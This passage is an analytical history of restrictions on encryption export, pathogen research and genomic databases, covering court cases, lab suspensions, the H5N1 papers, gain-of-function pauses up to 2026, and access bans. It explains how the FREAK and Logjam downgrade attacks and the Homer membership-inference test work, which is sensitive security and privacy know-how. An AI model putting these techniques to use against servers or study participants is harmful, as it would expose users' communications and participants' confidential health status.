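While companies negotiated over key lengths, three individuals sued for the right to publish encryption source code without a licence. The 1996 rule allowed printed books of encryption code to be exported freely but required a licence for the same code on a disk or a website. The Bureau of Export Administration said it controlled software for its capacity to encrypt, regardless of any ideas the code might also convey.

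Philip Karn, an engineer, had already tested this distinction. He asked the State Department about Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several ciphers. In 1994 the department decided that it did not control the book but that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition. Karn sued, and in March 1996 a federal district judge in Washington dismissed his case. The judge held that courts could not review the government's decision to list an item as a munition. He assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected source code, but he upheld the control because its purpose was unrelated to what Karn wanted to express. An appeals court sent the case back the next year, after control of encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department, without deciding the constitutional question.

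Daniel Bernstein's legal challenge to the export rules was more successful. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel in San Francisco held that source code is speech. Later that year she ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and in 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not get a proper hearing in court. It stressed that its holding was narrow and did not make all software expressive.

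On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the Bernstein opinion, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so it is not a precedent. The larger panel never decided the case, because the government changed the rules in January 2000. The case went back to Patel, who dismissed it in 2003 after the government indicated that it would not enforce what remained of the rules against Bernstein's work.

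Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that code is mainly a tool for getting something done. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the government may regulate code for what it does, as long as the regulation furthers a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court did not decide whether the export controls met this test, and it sent the case back because the rules had changed.

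*Junger* is therefore the appeals decision that still stands, and it is weaker than the often-cited *Bernstein* opinion. No appeals ruling in force holds the encryption controls unconstitutional. All three cases were about publishing source code, so even a complete victory would not have given anyone a right to sell finished software abroad.

### The January 2000 rule

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January and largely ended the grading of exports by strength. Companies could now export encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government users in every country except the seven under embargo for supporting terrorism. They could also export widely available retail products to governments. Banks, hospitals and merchants no longer had a special position, because other non-government users now had the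 same access.

The bureau relaxed its controls most for source code that authors gave away. They could post it online without a review if they sent the bureau the web address or a copy, and posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country. American companies could also share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without a review, which removed most of their deemed-export problem.

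Companies still had to submit most commercial products for a technical review, although they could start exporting to non-government users 30 days after filing a complete request unless the bureau told them otherwise. They also had to report some exports afterwards. Sales of non-retail products to foreign governments needed a licence, and the embargoes stayed in place. In October 2000 a follow-up rule, also titled the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items*, removed the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and other users for the European Union and eight other countries. The government still treated buyers differently according to who they were, but it no longer limited most of them to weaker products.

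### FREAK and Logjam

After January 2000 American companies no longer had to offer weak encryption, but much of their software still supported it. At first, servers needed this support to communicate with old export browsers. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK (Factoring Attack on RSA-EXPORT Keys), which used the leftover export mode against modern browsers.

When a browser opens a secure connection, it tells the server which kinds of encryption it can use. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) describes how an attacker between the two could change this request to ask for export encryption. The server would then answer with a 512-bit RSA key, the maximum under the 1992 agreement. Because of a programming error, many browsers accepted this key although they had never asked for it. The attacker then had to find the two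 prime numbers whose product made up the key. Researchers estimated that this would take under 12 hours and $50 of rented computing, according to Dark Reading's *FREAK Out*. Many servers reused one export key until they next restarted, so an attacker could break it once and use the result on many visitors.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested daily whether HTTPS servers (which deliver secure web pages) at all public internet addresses still accepted the weakened, export-grade encryption. More than a third of the sites with certificates that browsers trust were vulnerable, fifteen years after the rule ended. Among all HTTPS servers, the share was about 26 percent on 3 March, according to Help Net Security's *Search for vulnerable servers unearths weak, thousands-times repeated RSA keys*. A week later, a team from Royal Holloway, University of London, scanned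 the whole of the older internet address system and found that the share had fallen below 10 percent. If that many operators could switch the export mode off within a week, hardly any of them can have needed it.

Later the same year, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a second attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. It exploited a flaw in the design of TLS, the successor to SSL, so a browser could be vulnerable without any programming error. Logjam targeted the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Most of the work of breaking an exchange depends only on the prime number that the two parties agree on in public, so an attacker can do that part in advance. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Packet Storm, this preparation took a week for a 512-bit export prime, and each key then took about a minute to recover.

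The scans found that 8.4 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular web domains accepted export Diffie–Hellman, as did 3.4 percent of all browser-trusted sites, according to SecurityWeek. Because 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, a week's computation on that prime was enough to attack about 7 percent of the popular secure sites.

Besides the export rules, programmers' mistakes contributed, as did administrators who left an obsolete option switched on for years. But those mistakes would have done little harm if the software had never contained a deliberately weak mode. The researchers counted vulnerable servers, not attacks, so the actual damage is unknown. The risk fell on ordinary web users, including Americans, and the NSA's own website was among those that accepted export keys.

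David Adrian told Threatpost (2016) that his team had at first assumed nobody still supported export encryption. By 2016, the share of servers with RSA export keys had dropped from 37 percent to single digits. In January 2024, Shadowserver's *SSL FREAK Report*, which warns network operators about weak machines, still listed hosts that accepted these keys.

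## Pathogen research: registered laboratories, the H5N1 papers and funding pauses, 2001 to 2026

Governments can stop pathogen research more easily than they could stop encryption software, because they can close a laboratory or withhold a grant. Since 2001 US officials have suspended single laboratories and whole lines of research. They have been less able to restrict written results, which spread as easily as software. In 2011 they tried and failed to set up a system that would give only vetted people the details of two papers on bird flu.

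### The Select Agent Program

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, and five people died. US law then regulated shipments of dangerous pathogens between laboratories, but a laboratory could keep them without telling anyone. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain people from possessing such pathogens. The Select Agent Program cites the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 as its authority to regulate their possession, use and transfer.

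Select agents are listed pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service jointly run the program that regulates them. An organisation has to register before it can hold a select agent, and the registration covers particular agents at particular places. The organisation also appoints a responsible official, who makes sure that every registered area is inspected at least once a year.

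Each person who needs access then goes through a security risk assessment. According to the program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the FBI checks electronic records for grounds on which the law denies access. These include a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use and, for anyone who is not a permanent resident, citizenship of a country that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism. The employer vouches that the person has a legitimate need for access, and the FBI does not judge whether the research is worth doing. The program denied access to 18 people in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2025).

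By November 2003 the FBI had not finished checking everyone who already worked with these agents, and a strict reading of the new rules would have stopped their research until it did. According to a later Federal Register notice, the two agencies allowed provisional registration and access for applicants whose complete information had arrived by 12 November, so these researchers could keep working while the checks continued.

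A stricter tier, Tier 1, covers the agents that pose the greatest risk of misuse, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Since 2013 laboratories have had to assess each person's suitability before giving them access to these agents, and to watch for warning signs afterwards. The FBI concluded in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had sent the anthrax letters. He died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of person vetted access is meant for, and a one-off records check is a weak defence against someone like him.

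Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, and CDC carried out 119 of them on its own, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic*. Inspectors grade the problems they find by severity. Low-level problems are unlikely to pose an immediate threat, but a laboratory that repeats one can face enforcement. The most severe penalty is revoking the whole organisation's registration.

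Complying with these rules takes money and time. Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure their effect on research in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (2010). They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after 2002, mapped which institutions had published together, and compared the results with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules. After 2002, the restricted fields had more papers, more authors and more collaboration between institutions, and the work did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But authors entered and left these fields faster than in the *Klebsiella* field, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding as it had before 2002.

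The rules probably account for only part of that increase. Congress also spent heavily on biodefence at the same time, and new funding goes to buildings and training long before it produces papers. The study also could not count experiments that nobody attempted. Still, the study is fairly good evidence that scientists can work under a permanent vetted tier if the government pays for it.

### Texas A&M and Fort Detrick

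In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University was exposed to *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long, recurring fever. The university did not report the exposure to CDC at the time, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). The case came out because the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, requested the university's records while looking into laboratories that wanted to host a new national biodefence facility. Texas A&M told CDC in April 2007, a year after the worker's diagnosis. University officials said they had not thought they had to report exposure alone.

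CDC suspended the *Brucella* work that month. On 30 June, after reports of workers infected with a second agent, *Coxiella burnetii*, it stopped all the university's work with select agents, according to CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). (CIDRAP is a University of Minnesota research centre that runs an infectious disease news service.) Medical Xpress' *CDC suspends A&M research* (2007) reported that the order affected five laboratories and that investigators found at least seven cases in which the university had allegedly allowed unauthorised access.

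Before the work could resume, the university had to correct the violations and pass another inspection. It also offered a fine, at first of $10,000. After Elsa Murano became president, she proposed $1 million, saying she wanted research to resume sooner. Most earlier fines had been between $12,000 and $50,000, with one exception of $450,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. When Murano announced the deal in February 2008, the work had been on hold for nearly eight months and the inspection was still to come. The fine may have been worth paying, because the university had an $18 million federal biodefence grant to protect.

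The trouble at Fort Detrick began in May 2018, when a flood disabled the base's steam sterilisation plant, which treated laboratory wastewater. CDC inspectors came within days and, as they left, allowed the Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases to resume some research, according to KFF Health News' *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways?*. The institute switched to a chemical treatment system, which meant changing its equipment and working procedures.

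After an inspection in June 2019, CDC suspended the institute's registration on 18 July. Maryland Matters reported that staff had failed to follow local procedures, that some lacked regular retraining, and that the new wastewater system did not meet the program's standards. The U.S. Army said that nobody had detected infectious agents outside containment areas and that the public had never been at risk. CDC partly lifted the suspension in November. It restored the full registration in a letter dated 27 March 2020, a little over eight months after the suspension began, when the institute was already working on the new coronavirus.

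Both closures were punishments of a sort, so they sit close to the line between suspension and revocation for misconduct. For individual scientists, though, they were suspensions. Scientists are cleared individually, but the institution holds the permission to do the work. A scientist at Texas A&M could have passed every FBI check, followed every rule and never worked with *Brucella*, and still have had to stop work on 30 June.

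CDC handled reinstatement better at Fort Detrick, where it restored some access after four months. In both cases registered laboratories elsewhere kept working, so vetted access continued in the country as a whole. This continuity is easier to maintain with pathogens than with a hosted service, because the permissions are spread over many buildings and inspectors can close one without affecting the others.

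### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but does not pass easily between them. In 2011 two groups submitted papers on altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of independent experts, to review the papers.

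On 20 December, on the board's advice, the government asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, said officials were working on a way to give the full details to scientists with a legitimate need, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). This was tiered access applied to journal articles, with the findings public and the methods restricted.

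The journals were willing to consider withholding information from the H5N1 papers, on conditions. *Science* said its response would depend heavily on a written, transparent plan for giving the missing information to every responsible scientist who asked for it, according to a statement reproduced in National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?* No such system existed. According to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, John Steinbruner, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, had studied a similar scenario with colleagues about five years earlier and had realised that the government would need to build one.

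Officials now had a few months to invent a system for sharing the withheld details with vetted recipients, and existing law offered little help. Under a 1985 presidential directive, federally funded basic research was normally either classified or unrestricted, and the H5N1 papers needed something in between. Export law added a further difficulty. It exempts fundamental research that scientists are free to publish, but details that authors agree to withhold on security grounds may no longer qualify, so officials might have had to license their release to foreign scientists. Many of the people who needed the details most urgently were foreign, since H5N1 was killing people in countries such as Indonesia and Egypt. NIH had vetted applicants for human genomic data since 2007, but that system was designed to protect patients' privacy, and its operators had never had to judge whether an applicant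 might be a terrorist.

There was also a diplomatic problem. Under a 2011 agreement, countries share flu samples with laboratories abroad and receive vaccines and other benefits in return. The World Health Organization (WHO) warned on 30 December that the research could undermine this framework, in a statement listed in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). A country that had supplied the viruses would object to an American official deciding whether its scientists could read about them. At a WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2012, flu researchers and officials could not agree on who would hold the withheld details or decide on requests for them, and they favoured full publication after a delay.

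On 30 March the advisory board reversed itself and backed publication of revised versions of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, by Butler and Ledford, reports that in December the board had worried about bioterrorism and also about accidents, since a detailed paper might encourage more laboratories to take up the work. By March the members had new information about the viruses and the benefits of the research, and the government had issued new guidelines on dual-use research on 29 March. The board also had fewer options by then, because there was no channel for sharing the details only with vetted readers. Withholding them would have kept them from almost everyone, including the people who watched for dangerous changes in wild viruses.

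The Dutch government separately said that sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal was an export of dual-use technology under European Union rules and that he needed a licence. Fouchier at first said he would submit it without one. Erasmus then applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April 2012, and the paper appeared in *Science* that June. Erasmus later went to court to argue that it had never needed a licence.

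The European rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem held that neither exemption covered the paper, partly because the research had a practical aim. An appeals court in Amsterdam set this ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. It did not decide whether such a paper needs a licence, so a Dutch virologist with a similar manuscript today would be wise to ask first. The American encryption cases also ended without settling the question that had started them.

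Meanwhile, on 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had announced a voluntary sixty-day pause in experiments to make H5N1 more transmissible. The advisory board endorsed the pause and wanted it to continue until people agreed on how to balance academic freedom against public safety, according to LabOnline's *US biosecurity board speaks out on H5N1 concerns*. It lasted a year and, like the voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, worked because the field was tiny and its leading members cooperated. The researchers also chose when to resume, in January 2013, although their critics were far from satisfied.

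### The 2014 pause

The White House ordered the next halt on 17 October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and flu samples that summer and forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The government stopped new funding for what it called gain-of-function studies on influenza and on SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease. The pause covered research that made these viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through respiratory droplets, according to the NIH statement in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*. It excluded tests of natural viruses unless scientists could expect the tests to have the same effect.

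Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the White House had asked scientists to voluntarily stop work already under way, which left many unsure what to do. Refusing would have been awkward for anyone seeking another federal grant. NIH counted 21 affected projects. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project if it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security, and NIH eventually exempted ten of the 21, five on flu and five on MERS.

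This was a fairly good exemption because it had a stated test, a named official to apply it and few enough projects for someone to read them all. The high share of exempted projects suggests that the original definition covered much work that hardly anyone wanted to stop. Scientists had discovered MERS only two years earlier, for example, and they needed laboratory animals that could catch it so they could test treatments.

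The government had promised a risk assessment and a new policy, and the other eleven projects waited three years and two months before NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017. Under the replacement system, the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed proposals that seemed likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. Reviewers asked, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the benefits justified the risk. The department kept the reviewers' names and reasoning private, which annoyed people on both sides of the debate.

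By early 2019 the department had cleared two projects, from the laboratories of Kawaoka and Fouchier. The two were the best known of the excluded researchers, and they returned after more than four years, subject to a review they had not faced before.

### The 2025 suspension

The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024 that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It required officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

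The order applied this phrase to research on any infectious agent or toxin, not just three viruses, if the work could have significant consequences for society and sought or achieved one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist a useful drug. NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), a notice of 18 June, ended support for such research by foreign groups in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended support for the rest and gave grant holders until 30 June to search their projects for work that NIH had missed. The order allowed exceptions, which agencies were to report to the White House, but NIH said it would not accept requests for any.

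Staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute first listed the projects that might fall under the definition, then removed those they judged to be outside it, which would have narrowed the suspension. NIH's leadership called this inappropriate and ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to the NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

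In July 2025 NIH suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 among them that concerned tuberculosis. In a letter, Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, marked another 172 awards for possible suspension. Although pandemic viruses inspired the policy, it probably affected tuberculosis research because the definition has a clause on drug resistance, which is one of the main things that tuberculosis researchers study.

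The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy. Later that month, Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research. If so, the suspension was too narrow as well as too broad.

The replacement appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It creates a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after an independent body has checked that the project does not cross into the first. Under the 2017 system, scientists could argue that a dangerous experiment was worth the risk, but now they must show that their experiment falls outside the prohibited category and explain in a safety plan how they will keep it there. They can still make a limited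 argument from benefit, since a footnote provides that a contribution to medical countermeasures should count in the weighing.

The body should normally decide within 90 days. Research that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security can get an expedited review, which is limited to 30 days. A scientist whose project may have met the definition of prohibited research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failure to do so can lead to up to five years' ineligibility for federal life-science funds. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. It also does not ban privately funded work, though institutions covered by the policy must report such projects to their main federal funder. The administration says a ban on privately funded work would require new legislation.

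The new policy did not end the suspension, which will lift only when agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. On 28 July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that flagged projects remained paused. Agencies must set up the review body by 18 October 2026 and give research institutions their guidance by mid-November, though another passage of the policy gives departments 180 days for implementation guidance, which would run into January 2027. By early October 2026, the awards that NIH suspended in summer 2025 had been on hold for about fifteen months, and any that the new body has to review will be on hold longer.

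### Accident risk and lost research

The case for a pause rests on how bad the worst accident could be. An accident with an ordinary laboratory strain can kill the person who handled it and perhaps a few others, but one with a flu virus that is both deadly and easily transmissible could kill millions of people who never agreed to the experiment. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, argued when Trump signed the order that such research does not protect anyone from pandemics and might start one by accident. The events at Texas A&M and Fort Detrick support part of this argument. Both laboratories were registered and subject to inspection, yet Texas A&M did not report an infection until an outside group started asking questions.

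Estimates of the likelihood of such an accident differ by a factor of millions. Marc Lipsitch of Harvard and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated in 2014 that a year's work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus in one high-security laboratory had between a 0.01 and a 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied the historical rate of laboratory infections by the chance that an infected worker would set off a wider outbreak. Fouchier replied that his own laboratory had much better protection than those in their data, and estimated that it would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. More accident statistics would not settle the disagreement, which is about how closely one especially careful laboratory resembles the others. Fouchier's number is hard to believe, because real accidents often come from mistakes that the safety plan did not foresee.

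Supporters of the research say it shows surveillance teams which changes in wild viruses to worry about and helps vaccine makers prepare. NIH gave similar reasons in 2014 for having funded it. The benefit is hard to measure because sampling of wild birds and farms is patchy and the same mutation can behave differently in another strain. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic, asks for a single example in which dangerous gain-of-function research helped develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. But he also says, in *Headwinds and harm*, that failing to study natural viruses would be a dereliction of duty.

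His distinction counts against how NIH carried out the 2025 suspension. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) had promised that the order would not impede productive research. Two months later, about half of the suspended awards were for work on tuberculosis, a natural disease that kills more than a million people a year. The Treatment Action Group described these projects as basic studies of the bacterium. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) told NIH in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were hampering work on treatments and diagnostics. A year later, its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting the research.

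Lipsitch called the 2014 pause "really excellent news", and better facilities would not have satisfied him. He had the stronger argument about a handful of experiments on pandemic flu. Stopping 21 projects is a small sacrifice to avoid even a small chance of a pandemic, particularly when the urgent ones can get an exemption. The same reasoning does not apply to a tuberculosis laboratory, where an escaped strain would be a serious local problem but very unlikely to cause a pandemic. NIH staff had tried to separate the two kinds of project in 2025, and doing it properly would have taken them a few weeks.

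## Restricted biological databases, 2007 to 2026

The NIH database whose vetting system was little help with the H5N1 papers had already been partly closed in 2008. Since then, some large biological databases have stopped sending out copies and now keep the records on their own computers. This makes leaks easier to prevent, but it also means that a shutdown can cut off all of researchers' access.

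### How dbGaP works

NIH founded the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) in 2006, according to *Centralized Review of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias Biomedical Repositories*. dbGaP holds studies that link people's genes to their diseases and other traits. Many are genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of points.

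A study of cleft lip shows how the two tiers work. Anyone can read its questionnaires, consent forms and descriptions of variables, such as the mother's smoking and drinking, on the dbGaP website. According to *A genome-wide scan of cleft lip triads identifies parent-of-origin interaction effects*, people must apply to see the records of individual families.

Before the data arrive, an ethics board reviews the submission, and the institution certifies to NIH that sharing the data is consistent with what participants agreed to. Any limits in the consent forms become labels on the data. *Consent Codes* gives the example of participants who did not want their data used to make a commercial product. Their records would carry the label "not-for-profit use only".

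A scientist who wants individual records describes the planned research in a data access request. The applicant must be a permanently employed professor, senior scientist or equivalent, so a graduate student must ask a senior colleague to apply. An official of the applicant's institution also signs the request, making the institution answerable for what its staff do. A data access committee at NIH then checks whether the project fits the labels. Committees typically answer within several weeks, according to *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss*, a 2026 paper whose data are in dbGaP.

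Approved users accept a data use certification, which *Calibrated rare variant genetic risk scores for complex disease prediction* describes as a promise to store the data securely, not to identify participants and not to share records with anyone outside the project. Users must also report accidental releases and other incidents, according to *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research*, which compares NIH's data platforms. NIH can refuse future requests from people who break these promises, which is a serious threat to a university but not to someone who needs the data only once.

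### The Homer test

Until 2008, the open tier also included summary statistics, such as how common each genetic variant was among a study's patients. Researchers assumed that a frequency averaged over a thousand people revealed nothing about any one of them.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that this assumption was wrong. They were mainly interested in forensics and wanted to know whether a particular person's DNA was in a sample from many people. In mixtures they made from known donors, some with more than 200 people, they detected people who had contributed less than 0.1 percent of the DNA. A study's table of frequencies is like such a mixture, but easier to analyse because it has no laboratory noise from the mixing.

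The test uses markers, which are places in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. If the two versions at a marker are A and B, a person has zero, one or two copies of A. The test records this as a value Y of 0, 0.5 or 1. Pop is the frequency of A in a reference population of similar ancestry, and M is its frequency in the study. For each marker, the test computes

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

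D is positive when the person is closer to the study's frequencies than to the reference population's. It should be positive for a participant, because each participant pulls the study's frequencies slightly towards their own. For someone who did not take part, the positive and negative results should roughly cancel.

Here is an invented example with three markers:

| Marker | Y | Pop | M | Distance from Pop | Distance from M | D |
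|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.58 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 | +0.02 |

The average of D is 0.01, which hints that the person was in the study. To judge how strong the hint is, Homer and colleagues divide the average by its likely error:

T = average of D ÷ (standard deviation of D ÷ √number of markers)

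The standard deviation is about 0.0173 and the square root of 3 is about 1.73, so T is 1. A non-participant would score at least that high about one time in five, so three markers are too few to show that someone participated. T grows with the square root of the number of markers, so 300 independent markers with the same average and spread would give a T of 10, which a non-participant would almost never reach by chance.

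The example overstates how much one participant changes the results. In a study of 1,000 people, one participant shifts each frequency by only about a thousandth of the gap between their own value and the average of everyone else's. Nobody could detect this at a single marker, but across half a million markers the random differences largely cancel while the participant's small shifts add up.

The attack requires the attacker to already have the target's genotype at a great many markers. The reference population must also closely match the study's ancestry, or the test may mistake shared ancestry for participation. A successful attacker learns that the person took part, and perhaps that they were in the group with the disease, which could matter a great deal if the study was about schizophrenia or HIV.

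### The 2008 withdrawal

In late August 2008, as the paper came out, NIH removed the summary statistics from dbGaP's public pages and required the same application for them as for individual records. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and the Broad Institute in Massachusetts also withdrew data. According to *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World*, an account of a cancer genome consortium's access system, the 2008 paper prompted some researchers to suggest that restricted databases were better for genome data generally.

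Unlike most of the halts in this history, this one closed the public tier and left the vetted tier open. Researchers who already had approval for a study could keep using its data. People who had never needed approval now had to apply for it. A scientist who only wanted to know whether a variant was more common among diabetics had to make the same kind of application as one who wanted the patients' full records. NIH had no control over tables that people had already downloaded.

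Access to the summary statistics required an application for ten years. In November 2018 NIH returned them to open access for most of the studies it supports. An institution can still ask NIH to treat a study as sensitive, for example because the participants come from a small, isolated community or have a stigmatized condition, and access to that study's statistics then stays controlled.

The test worked as well in 2018 as it had in 2008, but NIH had come to think that the benefits of open statistics outweighed the small chance that someone would use the test. The decision to restrict access was reasonable at first, because NIH had promised participants confidentiality and had little time to study the problem, but ten years was too long. *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World* describes known abuses of shared genetic data as rare and quickly resolved, and NIH could have reopened most of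 the statistics much earlier by exempting the sensitive studies.

### The 2025 limits on countries of concern

On 2 April 2025, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would bar institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories, starting on 4 April. The ban affected repositories on cancer, Alzheimer's disease, mental illness, substance abuse and adolescent brain development, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. One was a cancer statistics database that many Chinese scientists used.

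The notice did not mention approved projects, but a spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that NIH was "ending any remaining ongoing projects" in those countries. Scientists there had passed the same committee reviews as everyone else and lost access without being accused of anything. Vetted users elsewhere were unaffected. The notice had no exemptions, appeal procedure or end date, which makes the measure closer to a ban than a suspension.

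The bar depends on where an institution is. As worded, it lets a Chinese citizen at a university in Ohio keep using dbGaP but blocks an American at a university in Beijing. This is almost the reverse of the deemed-export rule, which depends on a person's nationality, regardless of employer. A test based on the institution's location suits a database better, because the institution signs the agreement and stores the data.

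NIH described its ban as consistent with a broader Justice Department rule that took effect on 8 April. President Biden had ordered the rule in February 2024, and it prohibits Americans from knowingly engaging in certain data transactions with the same countries or people connected to them, according to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions* (2025). The rule applies to human genomic data once a transaction covers more than 100 Americans, even if the supplier has removed their names.

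The Justice Department's rule lets companies send data to foreign regulators when they need approval for a drug or medical device, and it lets many clinical trials continue. Data that anyone can get from an open repository fall outside the rule, and the department can license other transactions. The rule also exempts US government business, including work under federal grants. That exemption would probably have covered much of the sharing that NIH stopped, so NIH went further than the rule required.

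NIH (2025) announced similar limits on human biospecimens, such as blood and tissue, in September. Ropes & Gray reported that from 24 October the policy prohibited sharing them with institutions in the six countries, with limited exceptions. NIH's notice on operational standards also set new security requirements for the repositories that month. These requirements seem likely to protect participants better than the country list does, because they apply wherever the user is.

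### GISAID

GISAID began in 2008 as a database of influenza genomes and became the largest collection of genomes of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19. Its terms, unlike dbGaP's, were designed to reassure laboratories, especially in poorer countries, that feared others would publish discoveries from their sequences first and give them no credit. People can use the data free of charge if they register and agree to acknowledge the contributors and not pass the sequences on.

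By early 2021, GISAID's access arrangement had persuaded laboratories in more than 160 countries to share over 700,000 coronavirus genomes. Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* reported at the time that a dozen scientists had complained of an opaque application process and unexplained interruptions to their access. Some had received angry telephone calls or threatening legal letters about GISAID's rules against resharing.

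The best-known suspension came in March 2023. Florence Débarre, an evolutionary biologist in France, found that Chinese scientists had uploaded genetic data from the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the first known Covid patients had worked or shopped. She and colleagues outside China concluded that the data showed mammals had been at the market, and told the WHO. GISAID suspended all the authors after they posted a report and restored their access a day later, according to Science Chronicle (2025).

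GISAID accused the group of trying to publish before the Chinese team that had collected the samples, *The Hindu* reported. Members of the group replied that they had tried to work with the Chinese team, and one wrote that they had sent GISAID proof. If GISAID restored their access because of that proof, it should have asked for the proof before cutting them off. A month later, *Science* reported that GISAID had cut off other researchers, possibly because they had criticised it. GISAID denied retaliating and promised to improve its governance, according to the *South China Morning Post*.

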